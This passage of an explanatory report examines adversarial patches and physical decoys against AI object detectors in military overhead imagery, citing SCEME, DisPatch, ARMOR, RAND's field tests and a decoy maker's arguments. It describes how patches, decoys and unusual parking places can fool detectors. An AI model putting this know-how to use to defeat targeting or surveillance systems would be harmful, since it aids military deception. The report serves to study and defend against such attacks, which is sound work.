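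Context helped more with stop signs, especially when the system had to keep false alarms rare. When 0.1 percent of unaltered regions were wrongly flagged, SCEME caught 54 percent of 1,000 altered signs, compared with 33 percent for the version without explicit context. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the figures were 93 and 91 percent. A low rate matters in overhead imagery because if a satellite scene produced 10,000 regions to check, even 0.1 percent would mean about 10 false warnings.

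SCEME does not change Faster R-CNN's weights, so it does not reduce the detector's ordinary accuracy, but it can give false warnings. In one picture, an attack changed the label of a horse, and SCEME then flagged the unaltered person next to it. Li and colleagues say this was rare.

Li and colleagues' test favoured SCEME in one respect, because the attacks were designed to fool Faster R-CNN and not SCEME. *ADC* (2021) proposes attacks meant to evade context checks as well. SCEME also needs many examples of each kind of object, and few armies have that many pictures of an enemy's launchers. In COCO, Li and colleagues trained their small networks for only the 11 of 80 categories with the most data.

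### How the two approaches conflict

The invented launcher example shows what a defender gains and loses by ignoring the setting. The first system starts with odds of 1:10 in an expected setting and 1:1000 in an unexpected one. Suppose a second system always starts with odds of 1:50. Both systems have an alarm threshold of 4:1 and multiply the odds by 200 for a real launcher, 50 for a decoy, and 60 for a blurred view of a real launcher.

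| Object and setting | System that uses the setting | System that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Real launcher, expected setting | 20, alarm | 4, alarm |
| Decoy, expected setting | 5, false alarm | 1, no alarm |
| Real launcher, unexpected setting | 0.2, miss | 4, alarm |
| Blurred real launcher, expected setting | 6, alarm | 1.2, miss |

When a recognizer ignores the setting, the decoy no longer benefits from its surroundings, and the recognizer detects the launcher in an unusual setting but misses the blurred one. Small, blurred targets are common in overhead images, which is why Zhang, Lu and Zhang added context to their detector.

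A context check has nearly the opposite weaknesses. It might expose a patch that makes a launcher look like a bus, if buses do not belong in that scene. But it passes a decoy at a tree line, because the decoy fits its scene and has no patch on it. It may also treat a correct report of a real launcher in a supermarket car park as an error, because launchers do not fit that setting.

The result then depends largely on what the system does with a flagged object. If it discards the report, an adversary could hide a launcher by putting it somewhere unusual, such as a car park. If it sends the image to an analyst, that launcher may get more attention than one in a wood. A defender could combine the approaches by using a detector that relies little on context and using the context check only to rank reports for human review. This would take more of the analyst's time, and neither Saha's nor Li's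 team tested such a combination, or tried its own defence on decoys or overhead images.

### Removing patches and training against them

Van Etten found that some patches are easier to detect than the vehicles they hide, but an adversary can design a patch to avoid this. Saha and colleagues trained a network that recognized 98 percent of pictures with their corner patches. They then computed new patches to fool both this network and YOLOv2. The network recognized only 5.5 percent of pictures with the new patches, which were still almost as effective against YOLOv2 as the old ones. Its mean AP was 57.7 percent with the new patches and 56.2 percent with the old.

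Blurring the image failed similarly. It raised mean AP under attack from 56 to 72 percent, but mean AP fell to 53 percent when Saha and colleagues included the blur in the computation of the patch.

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, try to repair the picture without first knowing what a patch looks like. A diffusion model, a program that generates images, redraws alternate squares of the picture, as on a checkerboard, from the squares around them, and then redraws the remaining squares. Their method then compares the redrawn picture with the original, sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed, and replaces only the group that changed more. A patch should change a lot because the model has learned to draw ordinary scenes.

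Ma and colleagues report a best overall mean AP of 89.3 percent against patches that hide objects. Against patches meant to create false objects, the defence lowered the attack's success rate to 24.8 percent. They also report that it still works against attackers who know about it. These results are for object detection in general, and the method could have trouble with overhead images. A vehicle a few pixels wide may fit inside one square of the checkerboard, so the model would have to redraw it from the surrounding ground and might well draw more ground. If the redrawn square differed enough from the original, the program would remove a real vehicle from the image. Vehicles in unlikely places would be most at risk. Ma and colleagues argue that replacing a harmless area does little damage, but this may not hold for such small targets.

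Other defences change how the detector learns. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) work with cars seen by a fixed overhead camera. They assume that the defender has fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the site, which is more realistic for military use than the huge collections in most experiments. The detector trains first on ordinary images, then on images in which everything outside the cars' boxes is black and each car carries a patch of random pixels. The third and last phase mixes the ordinary images back in, because otherwise the detector might learn that anything that isn't black is a car.

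With this defence, the detector's confidence in cars without patches stayed above 0.90. When the cars had adversarial patches on their roofs, confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and Wang and colleagues report that tests with printed patches confirmed the improvement. This defence is the most relevant of the group to vehicles seen from above. It also blacks out the background, which makes it promising against ground sheets and unusual parking places, but its threat model covers only roof patches and it has not been shown to work against these other methods.

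Training directly on adversarial patches is difficult. *IPG* (2025) says that computing a new patch at every training step is impractical because patches can appear in so many positions, and calls comprehensive protection "elusive". Saha had similar trouble, with one attempt taking almost six days and leaving the detector with a mean AP of only 64 percent on ordinary images. Other defences limit how far a patch's influence can spread. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), methods based on PatchGuard do this with small receptive fields, then mask different parts of the network's features to see whether the output changes. Small receptive fields can reduce performance, as they did in the immune version of YOLOv2.

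### Telling decoys from vehicles with other sensors

None of the patch defences can remove a well-made decoy, because its pixels contain nothing abnormal. A defender needs information that the ordinary image lacks, and War on the Rocks' *To Survive, Deceive* (2021) describes two possible sources. Hyperspectral sensors, which separate radiation into many narrow bands, can help identify what a surface is made of. Radar interferometry, which compares radar images of the same place, can reveal that vehicles have passed. An inflatable tank's fabric or lack of fresh tracks might therefore reveal that it is a decoy.

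The article describes what these sensors can do in principle but doesn't test them on decoys. Published measurements comparing decoys with real vehicles are hard to find, perhaps because armies have good reason to keep such results secret. Decoy makers also offer heaters and radio emitters, but their claims are no better tested.

An invented example shows why adding sensors helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. The first three columns of numbers give the probability that each sensor's software reports a vehicle, and the sensors' errors are independent.

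| Object | Optical | Thermal | Radar | At least two report it | All three report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle, warm engine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 97% | 73% |
| Real vehicle, cold engine | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 88% | 32% |
| Simple decoy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12% | 0.6% |
| Decoy with heater and reflector | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 65% | 22% |

Either rule rejects most simple decoys. Against the better decoy, the defender must either accept many fakes or miss most of the real vehicles with cold engines.

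The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with light. Its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, and discarded her previous path each time. According to the study, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

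The RAND team recommends that software keep a continuous record of each object and add new observations to it, even when the software changes the object's label. This should help against a patch that works only from some angles. It could also help with decoys, if the record shows that a supposed launcher has not moved, warmed up or left tracks for a week. But many real launchers also stay parked for long periods, and Ukrainian crews move their fake Patriot equipment so that staying still does not expose it. The team did not test the approach on decoys.

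### What retraining can and cannot do

In the same RAND study, retraining almost fully restored a detector's accuracy. The team trained the detector on radar images made by inserting MSTAR vehicles into larger scenes, then simulated corner reflectors, which are metal shapes that send a strong echo back to the radar. A reflector 1 foot (30 centimetres) wide at the centre of each vehicle lowered mean AP from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, mean AP rose to 56 percent.

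The retrained detector was tested on the same kind of reflector, in the same position, as in training, so the result shows only that it could learn to recognize a known disguise. Retraining worked because the reflector left enough of the vehicle visible. The team expects that much larger reflectors, or several together, could hide a vehicle completely. Retraining would not help then, because the sensor would receive no information about the vehicle.

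An adversary can also keep changing the disguise. According to Zhang and colleagues at RAND, a software update may take hours and retraining staff may take weeks, but the time needed to notice an attack varies greatly and depends partly on luck. Suppose the defender needs 28 days to notice a new paint scheme on trucks and 2 days to update the detector. The paint then works half the time if the adversary repaints the trucks every 60 days, and all the time if it repaints them every 30 days.

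A recognizer's users usually discover decoys sooner than hidden vehicles. A drone that attacks a fake launcher may film plywood in its last seconds, which gives them a labelled example. If they noticed a new decoy design in 4 days instead of 28, it would work for only 6 days out of 60. A successfully hidden truck leaves no record of the recognizer's error. The RAND team recognizes this disadvantage and recommends that people regularly look for patterns in the software's failures.

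Maurin likewise expects a new decoy to have a short "window of first exposure" before the enemy retrains, though he says its length is unknown. Retraining fails if a decoy and a real launcher look the same at the camera's resolution. The program can then only score both lower or tell them apart by something else in the pictures. If most of the known decoys stood at tree lines, it might start classifying launchers at tree lines as fake, and the side using the decoys could then park real ones there.

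### RAND's assessment of adversarial patches

The RAND study is the fullest public assessment of whether an adversary could use such attacks in war. In its scenario, the US military searches for a valuable enemy asset with optical cameras, radar and intercepted communications. Software examines the data, and people confirm what it finds. The enemy can change only physical objects and its own transmissions. The study covers only attempts to hide the asset and leaves decoys to future work.

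The team first tested how much an attacker needs to know about a classifier. Their simple classifier for small everyday photographs was right 73 percent of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of it reduced its accuracy to 8 percent, and one who had neither the training data nor the design still reduced it to 18 percent. Keeping the training data and design secret therefore helped only a little in this test, where the attacker could alter every pixel.

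Keeping several classifiers in reserve, in case the enemy stole one, reduced accuracy under attack. Each had to be trained on a third of the data and was correct only 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the original classifier under the same attack.

For a more realistic test, the team drove a Jeep through high desert and filmed it with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attacked three Faster R-CNN detectors with full knowledge of each. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they sometimes disrupted the detectors at low altitude, for example by making them split the Jeep into two objects. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly enough.

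The team concludes that a patch might have to be as big as a football field to work at realistic distances, which would rule out using one on a moving vehicle. They recommend that defenders run detectors on each image at several sizes, since a pattern is unlikely to work at all of them.

That conclusion is reasonable for an aircraft watching from 250 kilometres away, one of the cases the team considers, but less convincing for small drones. Du's roof patches, little more than a metre long, greatly lowered the scores of some cars filmed from 60 metres, twice the height at which the Jeep's patches failed. Results depend on the camera as well as the height, and an attack drone gets much closer than a surveillance aircraft. The detectors were also poorly suited to the Jeep, since none had a class for it and one often labelled it a building. The test is therefore not a good guide to how a purpose-built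 military detector would respond.

The team also argues that even if a patch worked in 99 percent of video frames, a detector processing 30 frames per second would find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer. A defender who acted on one detection in a hundred frames would also face many false alarms.

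The study's audio tests support its broader point that simple tricks can work better than sophisticated ones. Speaker-identification software was right 82 percent of the time on average. A computed disturbance lowered this to 70 percent, while reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to the US military than academic research implies, because they require too much knowledge and are hard to carry out. The weak outdoor results of Du's ground strips fit this conclusion for patches. But the team adds that cheaper and more practical techniques often exist, and it did not test the obvious option of parking a launcher in an unexpected place.

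Other reviews are also sceptical of computed attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions, and says ordinary hacking is often more practical for someone who has access to the system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Good network security can stop an enemy from copying a detector and computing patches against it, but it does not prevent the use of physical decoys such as inflatable tanks.

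### Maurin's case for decoys

Maurin's article of October 2026 covers what RAND left out. He wants armies to direct deception at the enemy's whole chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions, and to coordinate it from small units up to corps. His company, Fog Defence, develops decoys, so he stands to gain if armies agree. But he admits that he has not observed the effect on automated classifiers. He also notes that outsiders cannot see what these classifiers decide, and that people still run some targeting chains without them.

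Maurin, who sells decoys, is also cautious about their economics. He says Russia's decoy drones cost less than $10,000 and may draw interceptors that cost several hundred thousand dollars or more. On the ground, however, a high-end inflatable vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000, while a Ukrainian commander puts a mass-produced attack drone at $400 without its explosive and special sensors. A decoy that only uses up such drones would lose money. Maurin would like to see radio and heat emitters that cost a fraction of $400, but he knows of no documented use of them.

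The gap narrows or disappears for the cheap decoys that Ukrainian volunteers build. Maurin also argues that an expensive decoy can be worth its price if it lets real troops move unnoticed. That benefit depends on how long the decoy fools the enemy, which nobody has publicly measured for automated classifiers.
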